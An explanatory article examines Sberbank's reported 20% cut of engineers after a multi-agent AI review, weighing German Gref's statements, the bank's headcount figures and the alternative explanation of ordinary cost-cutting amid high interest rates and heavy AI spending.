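# Sberbank's 20% cut in engineers after an AI review of its work

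## What Gref announced and whom the 20% counted

In 2025 Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, used an AI system to review its projects and staff and propose which to cut. Its chief executive, German Gref, announced this on 19 November 2025. He put the cut at 20% and said the bank would finish it by 1 January 2026. On 11 February 2026 he referred to 20% of the bank's engineers and said the bank had since paused. Some news reports described the cut as a fifth of all Sberbank employees. That is almost certainly wrong, because the bank's headcount fell by only about 5% over the year. The size of the cut depends on which group Gref meant.

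Sberbank dates from 1841. The Russian state controls it through the Finance Ministry, which holds half of the issued shares plus one, according to Sberbank's *Summary Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, which Gref signed as chairman of the executive board. Reuters, in *Russia's Sberbank targets record profits, warns of slowing consumption*, calls it the country's biggest bank. At the end of 2025, the group (the bank and its subsidiaries) had 291,795 full-time employees, and the bank had 10,638 offices across Russia. It also employs many programmers. Slides from Sber, the bank's current brand name, list about 25,000 "digital people" among 245,000 employees in 2021, up from about 13,000 in 2018.

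Gref credited the review to a multi-agent system, which is a set of AI programs, usually built on language models, that divide a task and pass results to one another. For instance, one program might gather a project's spending records, another might compare them with what the project delivered, and a third might draft a recommendation. Sberbank has developed such systems for other jobs too. Babenkov, in *Претиум. Новый уровень эффективности*, presents one from the bank's property department, separate from the staff-review tool, that monitors business processes, analyses the digital traces they leave and looks for savings of at least 10% on the cost of running more than 17,000 properties.

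"AI layoffs" can mean two things. In selection by AI, a system helps decide which projects or people to cut. In replacement by AI, software does the work the dismissed people used to do. An employer can do either without the other. A bank could use a program to choose which engineers to dismiss and then abandon their project, so nothing would need to take over their work. It could also have managers choose which loan officers to dismiss after a scoring program has taken over the officers' decisions.

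Gref had talked for years about AI replacing workers. In The Moscow Times' *Sberbank to Computerize 80% of Decisions by 2021*, he forecast that AI would make four-fifths of the bank's decisions within about five years and that "tens of thousands of people" would lose their jobs as a result. In November 2025, he instead described using an AI review to select which engineers to cut.

### AI Journey, 19 November 2025

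The tenth AI Journey conference ran from 19 to 21 November at Sberbank's headquarters in Moscow, and President Vladimir Putin spoke on the first day, as TASS reported in *Putin delivering speech at international AI conference in Moscow*. The job cuts came up there, The Moscow Times reported in *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025), after Putin asked whether Sberbank planned to invest in satellite development. Gref answered that the bank's heavy spending on AI left little room for other investments, and Putin urged him to use AI to reduce non-essential expenses.

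Gref then told Putin that Sberbank had used a multi-agent system that year to "cut 20% of the staff we analyzed and identified as inefficient". He said the bank would "complete this reduction by Jan. 1". It was also closing inefficient projects, he added, and both the dismissals and the closures freed resources. Putin disputed the word "inefficient" and blamed managers.

The figure first appeared in Gref's spoken answer to the head of state, who had just asked for savings. He was not reading out a statement with defined terms, and his sentence is ambiguous. The most natural reading is that the system analysed part of the workforce and the bank decided to dismiss 20% of that part. The sentence could also mean that the bank analysed all its staff and found a fifth of them inefficient. Taken word for word in English, it could mean that the bank dismissed 20% of the people the system had marked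 as inefficient and kept the rest, but that would be an odd thing to boast of and doesn't fit well with Gref's next remark, that the bank was cutting inefficient employees' jobs. Some of the ambiguity may come from the translation.

Gref also talked to journalists at the conference. Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025) quotes him there on the AI budget, which he put at 150 billion roubles for 2025. A narrower account of the job cuts also seems to come from remarks to reporters. Particle.news' *Sber to Cut Nearly 20% of Staff by Jan. 1* attributes to Gref the explanation that the cuts affected the bank's central apparatus (its head office, not its branches) and the project teams that develop its products. This is second-hand, since Particle.news condenses other outlets' reports, but the Russian news site www1.ru also describes the November plan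 as a cut of a fifth of central-office employees. The account also fits what Gref told Putin, because a review that ends in the closure of projects has to look mainly at the people who work on projects, and few of them work in branches.

### The Public Administration Congress, 11 February 2026

Twelve weeks later Gref spoke to officials at the First International Congress of Public Administration, held on 11–13 February 2026 at the Presidential Academy in Moscow. The academy organised the congress with the support of the government and the Presidential Administration, and more than 1,200 people took part, including regional governors, members of parliament and heads of state corporations, according to the Higher School of Economics' *The First International Congress of Public Administration*.

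www1.ru quotes Gref as telling them: "We reduced 20% of our staff last year, 20% of engineers." Three years earlier this would have been unthinkable, he said, because the number of engineers was "growing exponentially". The bank had "reduced living people", which had come as a shock inside the company. It had now paused but would, in principle, need to go on.

Gref said "20% of our staff" and then "20% of engineers". He may have meant that Sberbank cut a fifth of its staff and also a fifth of its engineers, but it is much more likely that he was correcting the first phrase with the second. He went on to talk about a group that had been growing exponentially, which fairly describes Sberbank's programmers but not its workforce as a whole.

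The odd phrase about living people presumably comes from a Russian verb that means both "to reduce" and "to make redundant". Gref seems to have been stressing that the bank dismissed employees and did not just remove vacant posts from its staffing plan. The distinction affects the arithmetic because a count of actual employees excludes vacant posts.

Gref did not mention AI in the words that www1.ru quotes. The surrounding article connects the engineers' cut with the AI review. It opens by saying that the bank made the cut with the help of artificial intelligence, then recalls his November remarks as background. It is reasonable to infer that both sets of remarks concern the same cut, because the percentage and year match, and in February he spoke in the past tense of something he had promised in November to complete by the new year. But the only explanation he gave in February for cutting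 engineers was that their numbers had grown too fast. A bank could reach that conclusion without AI, and nothing he said then establishes that the system chose which engineers went.

Another part of the same speech could easily give the impression that AI had taken over the work of a fifth of Sberbank's engineers, though Gref did not say so in either part as reported. Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026) does not mention engineers. It reports Gref's claims that AI now makes 99.9% of decisions about individual customers and on average 75% of those about companies, two products excepted, and that a company now waits five to seven minutes for an answer. "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes," he said. These claims are about replacing the people who used to make decisions about customers.

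Gref's remark that the cut would have been unthinkable three years before leaves a little room for such a claim. Programming tools based on language models improved greatly in those three years, and a bank whose engineers each produce more code may decide it needs fewer of them. Gref may have meant something like this, but the reason he gave was about hiring.

Research by Sberbank's own analysts also suggests that AI would not fully replace engineers. Meduza's *AI could replace 13% of Russian workers, according to Sberbank study* (2026) summarises a study by the analysts and the All-Russian Research Institute of Labor. According to the study, AI could affect 51% of working Russians. It could entirely take over the work of 13%, including sales staff, accountants and executive assistants. The other 38%, including engineers, managers, teachers and doctors, would have to reorganise their work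 around the technology. This makes it harder to assume that Sberbank thought AI could already do its engineers' work alone, although a forecast for the whole Russian economy, published a year after the cuts, cannot establish why one bank dismissed particular people.

### Four groups that the 20% could describe

The two statements and the reports about them refer to four different groups: all staff, the staff the system analysed, the central apparatus with the project teams, and the engineers.

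The claim that Sberbank would cut 20% of all staff comes from shortening the original statement. The Moscow Times opened its November article by saying that Sberbank would lay off 20% of its employees, but the quotation further down limits the figure to staff whom the bank had analysed. A headline has no room for that limit, and omitting it makes the claimed cut several times larger.

"The staff we analyzed" is the description closest to Gref's own words in November, but it is also the least informative, because he gave no number for that group. These people may have been the central apparatus and project teams mentioned in the reports. If the system examined exactly those departments, the two descriptions refer to the same employees. If it examined only some of the head office, such as the teams with large budgets, the analyzed group was smaller, and so was the cut.

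It is less clear whom Gref meant by "engineers", and his two sentences are compatible with two readings. He may have used the word in February as shorthand for everyone in the departments under review, many of whom write software. Or the engineers may be one profession among several there, and the 20% may apply only to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the central apparatus and the project teams had 60,000 people, half of them engineers. Cutting 20% of the whole group would remove 12,000 people, while cutting 20% of the engineers would remove 6,000 and leave open what happened to the analysts, designers, lawyers and product managers who worked with them.

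### What the headcount can settle

Sberbank publishes the size of the group's workforce in the notes to its accounts. The September figure comes from the interim accounts for the first nine months of 2025 (*Промежуточная сокращенная консолидированная финансовая отчетность*), and the year-end figure from the annual accounts. The last column shows each fall multiplied by five, which is the number of staff of whom that fall would be exactly 20%.

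| Date | Full-time staff in the group | Fall since the end of 2024 | Fall × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 308,092 | – | – |
| 30 September 2025 | 294,578 | 13,514 (4.4%) | 67,570 |
| 31 December 2025 | 291,795 | 16,297 (5.3%) | 81,485 |

It would be tempting to read the bottom right-hand cell as the number of people under review. That would be a mistake, because the fall in headcount is a net figure and Gref was talking about dismissals. The two are related as follows:

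change in headcount = hires − dismissals − other departures + staff of companies bought − staff of companies sold

Only the net change in headcount, −16,297, is known. Sberbank could have dismissed far more than 16,297 people and hired others in their place, or far fewer if many people resigned or retired and the bank left their posts empty.

Buying and selling companies probably had little effect on Sberbank's headcount in 2025. The group lists the same principal subsidiaries at the end of the year as at the beginning. It spent 2.3 billion roubles on acquiring subsidiaries, down from 19.7 billion the year before, and received 0.2 billion from selling them. These sums don't measure staff, but they make it unlikely that a large workforce joined or left the group in this way. Most of the change in headcount therefore probably came from hires, dismissals and ordinary departures, which the published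 total does not separate.

Even so, the equation rules out the claim about all staff. A fifth of 308,092 is 61,618 people. For the group to dismiss that many and end the year only 16,297 smaller, its hires would have had to exceed its ordinary departures by about 45,300. According to Meduza's *Russian banks ramped up hiring and raised pay faster than inflation* (2025), Sberbank's staff grew by 3.9% in 2024, when Russian banks were recruiting heavily. If that rate refers to the whole group, the net gain was about 11,600 people. A surplus of hires four times as large in the same year as mass dismissals is not plausible. On the same assumption, the group ended 2025 with nearly 5,000 fewer people than it had at the end of 2023.

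The sums are much less decisive for the narrower groups, because the 16,297 includes people who had nothing to do with a review of head-office projects. The number of bank offices fell by 886 during the year, from 11,524 to 10,638, and the total includes any jobs that disappeared with them. It also includes the job losses of January 2025 at four subsidiaries, which Meduza reported in *Russia's Sberbank is laying off IT specialists from its subsidiaries en masse* (2025). Some of the IT specialists who lost their jobs there would count as engineers in any ordinary sense, but Gref spoke of "our staff", and it is unclear whether he meant the bank alone or the group.

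The timing of the cut is also unclear. By 30 September, seven weeks before Gref announced the cut and set its deadline, 83% of the year's net fall in headcount had already happened. The group shrank by only 2,783 people in the last quarter. If the whole cut had fallen in those three months and nothing else had changed, the 20% would have been taken from fewer than 14,000 people. The quarterly totals fit two explanations. Dismissals may well have been running for months, since Gref said the bank had used the system "this year", and he may have been announcing a largely completed cut. Or many people may have been dismissed in the last quarter while recruitment elsewhere in the group masked the losses.

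A later remark by Gref suggests a rough ceiling for the size of the central apparatus. Vera Lavrentyeva (2026), in *В Сбере заявили о невозможности замены руководителя искусственным интеллектом*, reports him saying in September 2026 that about 200,000 people work in Sberbank's network. If "network" means the branches and their supporting offices, and if the number was similar at the end of 2024, then about 108,000 of the group's employees worked outside it. A fifth of them would be about 21,600, some 5,300 more than the group's net reduction in staff for the year. The central apparatus and the project teams must have been smaller than 108,000, because that figure would include everyone at the subsidiaries. The estimate is crude because it combines a round number from 2026 with a headcount from 2024, and Gref may have used "network" for the bank as a whole.

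The closest thing to a count of engineers is on Sber's slides, which split the 245,000 employees of 2021 into 128,000 in mass roles, 92,000 in other roles and 25,000 "digital people". That label may well include analysts and designers, and the figure was more than three years old when the cuts began. If the number had stayed at 25,000, a 20% cut would have removed 5,000 people. But it had nearly doubled in the three years to 2021, and Gref said in February that the growth had been exponential. If it had grown by the same factor again by the end of 2024, there would have been about 48,000 digital people, and a 20% cut would have removed about 9,600. Either cut fits easily within the net loss of 16,297 employees, leaving between 6,700 and 11,300 for branch closures, subsidiaries and posts that the bank did not refill. The year-end headcount therefore does not show how many engineers Sberbank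 dismissed.

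## Gref's case that an AI review found unneeded projects and jobs

Gref explained the cut by saying that Sberbank had been paying for projects it didn't need and that an AI system had helped find them. He never made the whole argument in one place, but most of it appears in his answer to Putin, his remarks to reporters in November 2025 and his speeches over the following year.

### The steps Gref described

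According to Particle.news, Gref said the multi-agent system analysed staff, marked jobs for elimination and proposed closing projects it rated ineffective. He said the bank would then remove the jobs attached to those projects, and that human experts checked the system's assessments and found more than 80% of them accurate.

It is unclear whether the AI system assessed projects or people first. According to www1.ru's account of Gref's November explanation, the bank was closing ineffective projects while the system selected employees whose work was useless, which would mean it judged individuals. If it started with projects, a good engineer could lose a job simply because the bank no longer wanted the product. Gref's words to Putin fit both versions, since he mentioned both inefficient projects and inefficient employees. His case is stronger if the projects came first. A project has a budget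 and a stated purpose, so an outsider can judge it more easily than one person's share of a team's code.

AI may also have found only some of the projects. In September 2026 the Siberian Information Agency reported, as background to a news story, that the bank had cut its head office by 20% as it dropped inefficient projects that AI had helped identify. The agency was not quoting Gref, but its account is more plausible than one in which AI found all the projects.

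### What remains undisclosed

Sberbank does not appear to have published a description of the system. In slides for IT directors, Veronika Vasilyeva, who leads operational consulting at Sberbank, lists six things a company should agree on before it launches an AI project. The table compares her list with what Gref and the news reports have said about the 2025 review.

| What to agree before launch | What is public about the AI review |
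|---|---|
| Scope of the process, its start and its result | Central apparatus and project teams; no number of people or projects |
| Starting figure, target, and who answers for the result | A 20% cut by 1 January 2026; no starting figure and no named owner |
| Main steps, decisions, roles and known exceptions | The four steps above; nothing on who took the final decision or on exceptions |
| Sources of information and which takes priority | Nothing |
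| Permitted actions, limits, and when a person takes over | The system made proposals and experts checked assessments; nothing on whether they checked every case |
| Test cases, tolerable error and monitoring | The experts' accuracy figure; nothing on how they tested or what error the bank would accept |

Gref did not name the AI models or say whether employees could appeal. He also did not say whether the 20% was a result of the review or a target the bank had set beforehand. This matters because a system instructed to find the weakest fifth will identify one however strong the whole group is.

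Sberbank has given more detail about related tools, and in each of them a person makes the final decision. Pretium, the system in Sberbank's property department, responds when an employee repeatedly misses deadlines or picks the wrong template. An AI assistant first offers instructions, training material and a test. If the errors continue, the system alerts the manager, who decides what to do. In October 2026 Sberbank presented Vibe PPM, a concept for managing a company's projects with AI agents as permanent participants. People state why they want a result and how they will judge it. An agent chooses who and what will do the work, checks the result against those criteria, and refers failures to a person. The concept bars agents from making decisions with irreversible consequences.

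Dismissal would surely count as such a decision. If the bank followed the same rule in 2025, people approved the closures and the job losses. But the concept came out almost a year after the announcement, and approval can range from carefully reviewing each case to signing a long list.

### An illustration of how such a review could work

*The following example is invented. It shows how a multi-agent review could work, not how Sberbank's did.*

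Suppose a team of 14 people runs a delivery-tracking service for small shops that costs 90 million roubles a year. One agent gathers the project's original plan, budget, task tracker, code and usage logs. Another compares results with cost. Under the plan, 40,000 shops would use the service, at 2,250 roubles each per year, but only 1,200 do, so each one costs 75,000. A third agent searches other teams' records for duplicated work and finds a shop dashboard that also tracks deliveries. A fourth drafts a recommendation to close the service, move its customers and three of its engineers to the dashboard team, and eliminate the other 11 jobs.

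An expert then reads the draft. She might find that the service has opened in only one region and that the logs leave out shops that reach it through a partner's app. The recommendation would then be wrong. The four agents' agreement on it would add no evidence, because three of them relied on what the first had collected.

A review of individuals would draw on different records. *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?* (2024) describes Talent Signal, a product from the HR software company Rippling. Talent Signal analyzes engineers' work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, and rates each engineer, for instance as "on-track" or "high-performing". It uses measures such as lines of code and peer reviews, along with the employee's job level, but not age, gender or length of service. Nothing connects it with Sberbank, but software that rated engineers by their digital records was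 on the market a year before Gref's announcement.

Gref uses the term "multi-agent system" broadly. In TASS's *Finance Ministry to introduce AI assistants to improve working processes*, he applies it to a set of assistants that would speed up the state budget process. Readers can therefore infer little from the term alone about the design of the tool that reviewed his staff.

### The argument, premise by premise

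**Large organisations keep running projects that are no longer useful, because somebody has to propose and defend closing them.** Sberbank is big enough for this to happen often. CIPR Digital Awards' *Программа технологической трансформации Legacy To Platform (L2P) Сбербанка* (2026) describes a six-year programme that moved more than 800 of the bank's systems to a common platform. It involved 718 teams in 67 "tribes", the bank's name for groups of teams. One difficulty was "grey zones", where it was unclear which part of the business owned a function. The end of the migration may have left some teams with less to do, although Gref did not give this as a reason for the cut. He also gave no count of closed projects, but a bank with so many teams and a fast-growing number of engineers very probably had some worth closing.

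Gref's argument depends on the idea that managers protect their own teams, though he does not seem to have said this outright. The person who knows a project best is often its manager, who may lose budget, staff and standing by admitting that it is useless. Head office can get round this by demanding the same percentage cut from every unit, but that cuts teams that earn money as deeply as teams that waste it. An AI review could improve on equal cuts even if it made many mistakes, and this is probably the best point in Gref's favour.

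**A system without such ties can judge all units by one standard.** A committee could hardly read the records of 718 teams, and its members would come from some of the units under review. Software can read all the records and assess each team with the same questions. The quality of the answers depends on the records and the questions.

Gref told Putin directly that closing weak projects frees money, and for the costs of the project itself this is hard to dispute. His argument for cutting the people on those projects is weaker. An engineer on a useless project may be a good engineer, and the bank could move that person to a better one. To justify a dismissal, Gref would also have to show that the bank had no better work to offer or that the person did the job badly. His February remark about the exponential growth in engineers suggests that the bank had too many. His phrase "inefficient employees"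 suggests poor work, but the only evidence he offered for that was the AI system's assessment and the experts' check.

### What it means for AI to be independent

Gref made his clearest case for AI's judgement at Sberbank's Investor Day on 12 November 2026. He said AI makes decisions much more rationally than people do because it is more accurate, faster and incurs fewer losses. He added that AI decides independently, and "in this sense it's very rational". He had just given the share of retail and corporate decisions that AI makes, so he was not talking about the staff review. But the same reasoning would apply to the review, and it includes a premise he had left unstated a year earlier, that AI is impartial.

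An AI review depends on data that people recorded and criteria that people chose, so it can reflect their biases even though a program has no career or friendships to protect. If team leaders wrote the progress reports, the data already reflects their wish to keep the project alive. Kirill Menshov, head of technology at Sberbank, said in an article on the AI Journey conference that agents can do better than people if they have relevant and correctly ranked data, and that the bank therefore faced a large-scale rebuilding of its knowledge systems. The AI review took place before that rebuilding was complete, so the agents may well have worked from patchy records.

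The criteria raise a similar problem. A test based on this year's revenue would favour finished products over research and over work that prevents security incidents. Vasilyeva warns in her slides that a model doesn't recognise a business exception unless somebody has described it. The system could therefore treat a project that exists only to meet a legal requirement as pure cost. Even if the system was independent of the managers it assessed, it depended on the executives who commissioned it and decided what "ineffective" meant, and they had their own interests.

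### Why lending is a different matter

Gref's best evidence for AI decisions comes from lending. According to Cyprus Mail (2024), AI was making all of Sberbank's decisions on consumer credit, mortgages and car loans by March 2024. Gref said then that AI made 40% of corporate lending decisions. In November 2026 he expected that share to reach about 80% by the end of the year, above the 75% target. He also told the February congress that the cost of risk, meaning losses on loans, was 60% lower than with manual processes, Interfax reported. The mix of loans may explain part of that gap, if the software handles the simple ones and people handle the difficult ones.

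Other large Russian banks have automated the same work. Interfax's *Artificial intelligence becoming widespread at biggest Russian banks* (2025) summarises a central bank paper on the country's 12 systemically important lenders. The lenders reported that AI was close to fully autonomous in scoring individuals and small and medium-sized firms. People still develop and validate the models, decide when to launch them, and must be involved in complex products and large requests.

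Loan scoring suits a machine because the bank can record whether each borrower repays, usually by a known date. A large bank has millions of earlier cases, so it can train a model on some of them, test it on the rest and measure the losses. It can also set interest rates to cover the expected errors.

An engineer's work has no outcome as clear as whether a loan is repaid. Several people write the same system, its value may take years to appear, and an engineer who prevents a failure leaves little evidence of it. Once the bank has closed a project, nobody can observe what it would have earned. The bank also has far fewer past projects than past loans to learn from, and it cannot spread the harm of a wrongful dismissal across other employees as it spreads the loss from a bad loan across other borrowers.

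Sberbank made a similar distinction within lending. Interfax's *Sberbank wants to boost share of lending based on AI decisions* reports a speech, apparently from 2023, in which Gref said that 60% of all loans needed no human intervention and that the eventual goal was 100%. He said everything "plain vanilla" already worked this way, but project finance did not. Project finance is lending against the future income of one large undertaking, such as a power station or a factory. Deciding whether an internal software project deserves more money is much closer to project finance than to approving a car loan, because there are few similar cases and much depends on a forecast.

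### The place of the review in Gref's longer programme

In 2016, Gref forecast that AI would make 80% of the bank's decisions by 2021. He told an audience at the Higher School of Economics that computers already made about half of the decisions that people had made five years earlier, The Moscow Times reported. He also expected the quality of decisions to become "significantly better". If his latest estimate holds, corporate lending will reach 80% about five years late. But the forecast covered all of the bank's decisions, and the lending figures don't show how many of those AI now makes.

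By February 2026 the aim had grown to removing people from all processes. Gref said that, looking five years ahead, he saw no banking function that the bank could not automate. In June he instead said that intelligent systems would solve increasingly complex problems on their own, while people set goals, made decisions and took responsibility, according to www1.ru's *Gref Announces a New Era of Management* (2026).

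Reports of Gref's Investor Day speech differ on how autonomous the bank expects to become. Lenta.ru wrote that the company did not expect to become more autonomous by 2029. The news agency Prime quotes him as saying he sees the organisation as "fully autonomous" by the end of that year, though under human control. The direct quotation is more reliable, and it fits what he said in February.

In the same speech Gref said that the bank would gradually hand over writing code and developing new products to AI. He placed this replacement in the future, a year after the engineers had gone. Prime reported that people would remain responsible for innovation, new business models and studying what customers need, because nobody could yet trust AI to rethink the basis of the business. A decision to close a product team often depends on a judgement about what customers will want, so by Gref's division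 of labour, AI could gather the evidence against a project, but people should decide whether to close it.

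## The case that this was ordinary cost-cutting

Sberbank had reasons to employ fewer engineers in 2025 regardless of what the AI review found. It had hired very fast, interest rates were high, the Russian economy was slowing, and the bank was about to more than double its spending on AI. On this view, management had already decided to save money and used the review to choose whom to dismiss, or perhaps only to give a better-sounding explanation.

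No named analyst seems to have argued that the cuts after the review Gref described in November 2025 were ordinary cost-cutting, so this is best treated as a hypothesis. But people in the industry had said much the same about Sberbank's earlier cuts. In December 2024 The Bell, an independent Russian business news outlet, reported that the bank was cutting contracts with outside developers. The Bell's sources gave financial difficulties as a key reason for IT layoffs across the country, according to Meduza's *Mass layoffs hit Russian IT workers as businesses try to conceal cutbacks* (2024).

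### The layoffs at Ecom.tech

Ecom.tech is the technology arm of Sberbank's online retail businesses, which include the delivery companies Kuper and Samokat, the marketplace Megamarket and the logistics firm SberLogistics. On 15 January 2025, ten months before Gref described the AI review, a Telegram channel called the IT Workers' Union reported mass layoffs at all four. Sources then confirmed the layoffs to the newspaper Vedomosti and the technology site CNews. Sberbank did not comment publicly, so every figure comes from employees, recruiters or the union. Meduza collected most of these figures, and *Russian Sberbank Starts Mass Lay-Offs Following Gazprom* (2025), from the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97, relays the CNews report.

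| Where | Size of the cut | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 30–50% of employees | IT Workers' Union |
| Ecom.tech | About 20% of 8,000 IT workers, or 1,600 people | A Kuper manager, to Vedomosti |
| Ecom.tech | Up to 50% of staff, starting with interns and junior specialists | The head of an IT recruitment firm, citing a senior Ecom.tech manager, to Vedomosti |
| Kuper | About 200 of 1,000 IT specialists | An Ecom.tech department head, to CNews |
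| Megamarket | About 25% of IT staff | A former Samokat employee, to Vedomosti; an Ecom.tech specialist, to CNews |

Some of these figures are for completed dismissals and others are for planned ones, which explains part of the disagreement. The union's range is probably the least reliable, because people who have just lost their jobs are the most likely to write to a union. The Kuper manager's 1,600 is the most specific estimate for all of Ecom.tech.

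The sources agree more on the reasons, and nobody in these accounts mentions AI. Personnel staff at Kuper spoke of "resource optimization", and a manager said the company had to cut costs to show a profit. The department head cited "budget cuts and orders from above". The recruiter said Sberbank had announced in January that it was halting investment in Ecom.tech.

The department head also told CNews that, to choose people for dismissal, the company told managers to "write two lists: the first wave is 45%, the second is another 9%", and that many did. Together the lists would have covered more than half the staff, far more than the fifth that Kuper had dismissed by then, so the company may have wanted a pool of names to choose from. Either way, somebody above the managers had set the percentages before anyone assessed the people.

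Ecom.tech, part of the Sberbank group, cut about a fifth of its engineers to save money, using lists that managers wrote. The match with Gref's 20% may be a coincidence, since it is a round number. But if "our staff" in his February speech meant the whole group, his 20% includes the people cut at Ecom.tech, and the AI review cannot explain those cuts.

This evidence is weaker for the bank's head office. Megamarket was losing money, and a profitable bank can close a struggling online shop without wanting fewer engineers elsewhere. A developer at SberTech, another subsidiary, described cuts outside online retail. He said management told staff in early December 2024 that it was "optimizing" unprofitable areas, and ended the contracts of outsourced workers, who made up a third of his team. It then merged development teams and moved programmers to vacant posts, but there were too few posts for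 everyone. If his account is right, Sberbank may not have been able to move all its good engineers from useless projects to better ones.

### Over-hiring, interest rates and a slowing economy

In February 2026 Gref said that the number of engineers had been growing exponentially, which is the explanation one would expect for ordinary cost-cutting. Ordinary cost-cutting also fits his remark that such a cut would have been unthinkable three years earlier. In 2022 the state offered IT workers exemption from military service and cheap mortgages to keep them in Russia, and employers raised their pay, according to Mironenko in *‘Silent’ tech layoffs despite massive labour shortages*. A bank that dismissed a fifth of its programmers at the start of 2023 would have lost them to its competitors. By the end of 2024 one of The Bell's sources was calling the market overheated, because specialists had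 been expensive to hire and companies' earnings had not risen nearly as much.

Higher interest rates reduced the value of what those specialists were building. The central bank raised its key rate to 21% in late October 2024, the highest since 2003. For example, if a software project will earn 100 million roubles in five years, that income is worth 68 million today at an interest rate of 8% (100 ÷ 1.08⁵), but 39 million at 21%. If the project cost 50 million to build, the same project, with the same engineers, would make sense at the lower rate and lose money at the higher one.

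The Bell's *Corporate cuts at Russia's blue-chips*, from January 2025, describes the effect of high interest rates on companies that borrow, including those profitable overall. Sberbank is mainly a lender, so high rates gave it better uses for its cash than a speculative software product, rather than leaving it short of cash.

Anastasia Ovcharenko, a partner at the recruitment company Kontakt InterSearch Russia, told The Bell that IT workers on investment projects with uncertain prospects were likely to lose their jobs. "These projects will be closed and their resources redistributed," she said. Ten months later Gref described Sberbank's review in very similar terms, but added the AI system. Ground News' *Massive layoffs in IT* reports that another recruitment firm, Fork-Tech, forecast that 15% to 20% of Russian IT specialists would lose their jobs in 2025, mainly because companies needed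 to cut expenses. Fork-Tech also sells outsourcing, so it had an interest in the story, and a forecast isn't evidence that the cuts happened. It does show that a cut of about 20% was within the range people in the industry expected without any AI review.

The economy was still weak when Gref announced the cut. In February 2026 he told analysts that economic growth had fallen from 4.9% in 2024 to 1% in 2025, that about 45% of industries were in decline and that investment had fallen for three quarters in a row (Interfax, *Sberbank awaits faster move towards 12% key rate*, 2026). By then the central bank had begun to lower its key rate, but only to 15.5% (Nabiullina, *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina*, 2026).

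VTB, another large state-controlled bank, also planned staff cuts. Its chief financial officer, Dmitry Pyanov, announced them on 28 November 2025, nine days after Gref's announcement. They would fall mainly on the operations and technology division and on head-office roles in parts of the retail business. Pyanov gave the bank's cost-to-income ratio as the reason. This ratio, the share of income spent on running costs, had risen to 65.7% in October from 52.2% a year earlier. The Moscow Times' *VTB Plans Small-Scale Staff Cuts to Improve Efficiency* (2025) does not report Pyanov mentioning AI.

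Two state banks, VTB and Sberbank, may have made cuts of broadly similar size in similar departments, and VTB explained its decision without AI. Pyanov put VTB's cut at "a few percent" of its whole staff, which numbered about 112,000 in 2024, while Gref's 20% referred to engineers. Measured against all staff, Sberbank's net reduction for the year was about 5%. VTB had the more obvious motive, however, since its costs were taking a growing share of its income.

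Sberbank made a record profit of 1.7 trillion roubles in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025* (2026). The Bell's sources had listed slipping profits at Sberbank among the causes of layoffs in late 2024, but its profit for that full year also rose. Financial distress therefore probably doesn't explain the cut in engineers. The bank could still have been cutting costs, because profitable companies cut jobs too, as Fortune (2026) reported of American employers in February. Managers who expect a weak economy may prefer to cut jobs while they can still do so calmly.

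### Cutting staff to pay for AI

AI was also a large new expense for Sberbank. Gref told journalists at the November conference that the bank had invested just over 100 billion roubles in AI in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, and would invest 350 billion in 2026, Interfax reported. Nearly all of it was for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, and he said it was not yet paying off. He had just told Putin that AI spending left little room for anything else. "It's an extremely expensive toy," he added, apparently of AI, according to The Moscow Times.

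If the bank dismissed engineers to free money for AI chips and model training, then AI caused the cut even though it didn't choose who left or take over their work. Their projects could have ended without anything replacing them. Gref came close to making this link when he told Putin that closing projects and cutting jobs freed resources, but he didn't say where the resources would go.

American companies have done something similar. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, describes how he and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years, along with financial reports and millions of employee reviews. As companies announced AI investments more often, they also announced AI-related job cuts more often. Some began the layoffs before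 investing, to free capital for the investment. The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero.

This is unlikely to have been Sberbank's whole motive. AI spending was to rise by 200 billion roubles in 2026. If the bank cut 5,000 to 9,600 engineers (a rough range based on its old staff figures) and each cost it 6 million roubles a year (an invented but generous figure), it would save 30 to 58 billion roubles, or 15% to 29% of the increase. The increase equalled only about 12% of the 2025 profit, so the bank could have paid for it without dismissing anybody. Gref also had a reason to stress the expense, since he was answering Putin's question about satellites.

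In December 2025 the finance chief, Taras Skvortsov, told investors that the bank would spend about 600 billion roubles over three years, mostly in 2026, and had to "invest upfront" to benefit later. At the same event Gref forecast that AI would bring the bank 550 billion roubles in 2026 and listed cost optimisation among the effects, according to Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025). Neither man said whether that total includes savings from the AI review. If it does, crediting the job cuts to AI also makes the return look better on an investment that Gref admits is not yet paying off.

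Sberbank's chief executive, Gref, sees little conflict between the economic and technological explanations. In early December 2026 he called AI the only way to raise productivity in a cooling economy.

### How far employers' claims about AI hold up

Many employers elsewhere have attributed job cuts to AI, and critics call the doubtful cases "AI washing". Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has an interest in promoting the technology, said in February 2026 that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, while AI does displace some workers. He did not know the proportions. Nobody seems to have measured them by checking a large sample of announcements individually, but several studies from 2026 address the question indirectly.

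The most quoted count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. American employers cited AI for 112,713 job cuts in the first seven months of 2026, about 24% of all the cuts they announced and twice as many as they attributed to AI in all of 2025. The firm records employers' stated reasons but doesn't test them, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

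Surveys of employers find far fewer such layoffs. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey in August 2026. Of the service firms that used AI, 4% said they had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. No manufacturer reported such layoffs. More than a third of the service firms were retraining staff instead, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). This is good evidence that such layoffs are uncommon among firms in the region, but it doesn't contradict Challenger's count, because a few very large employers can account for most of the jobs.

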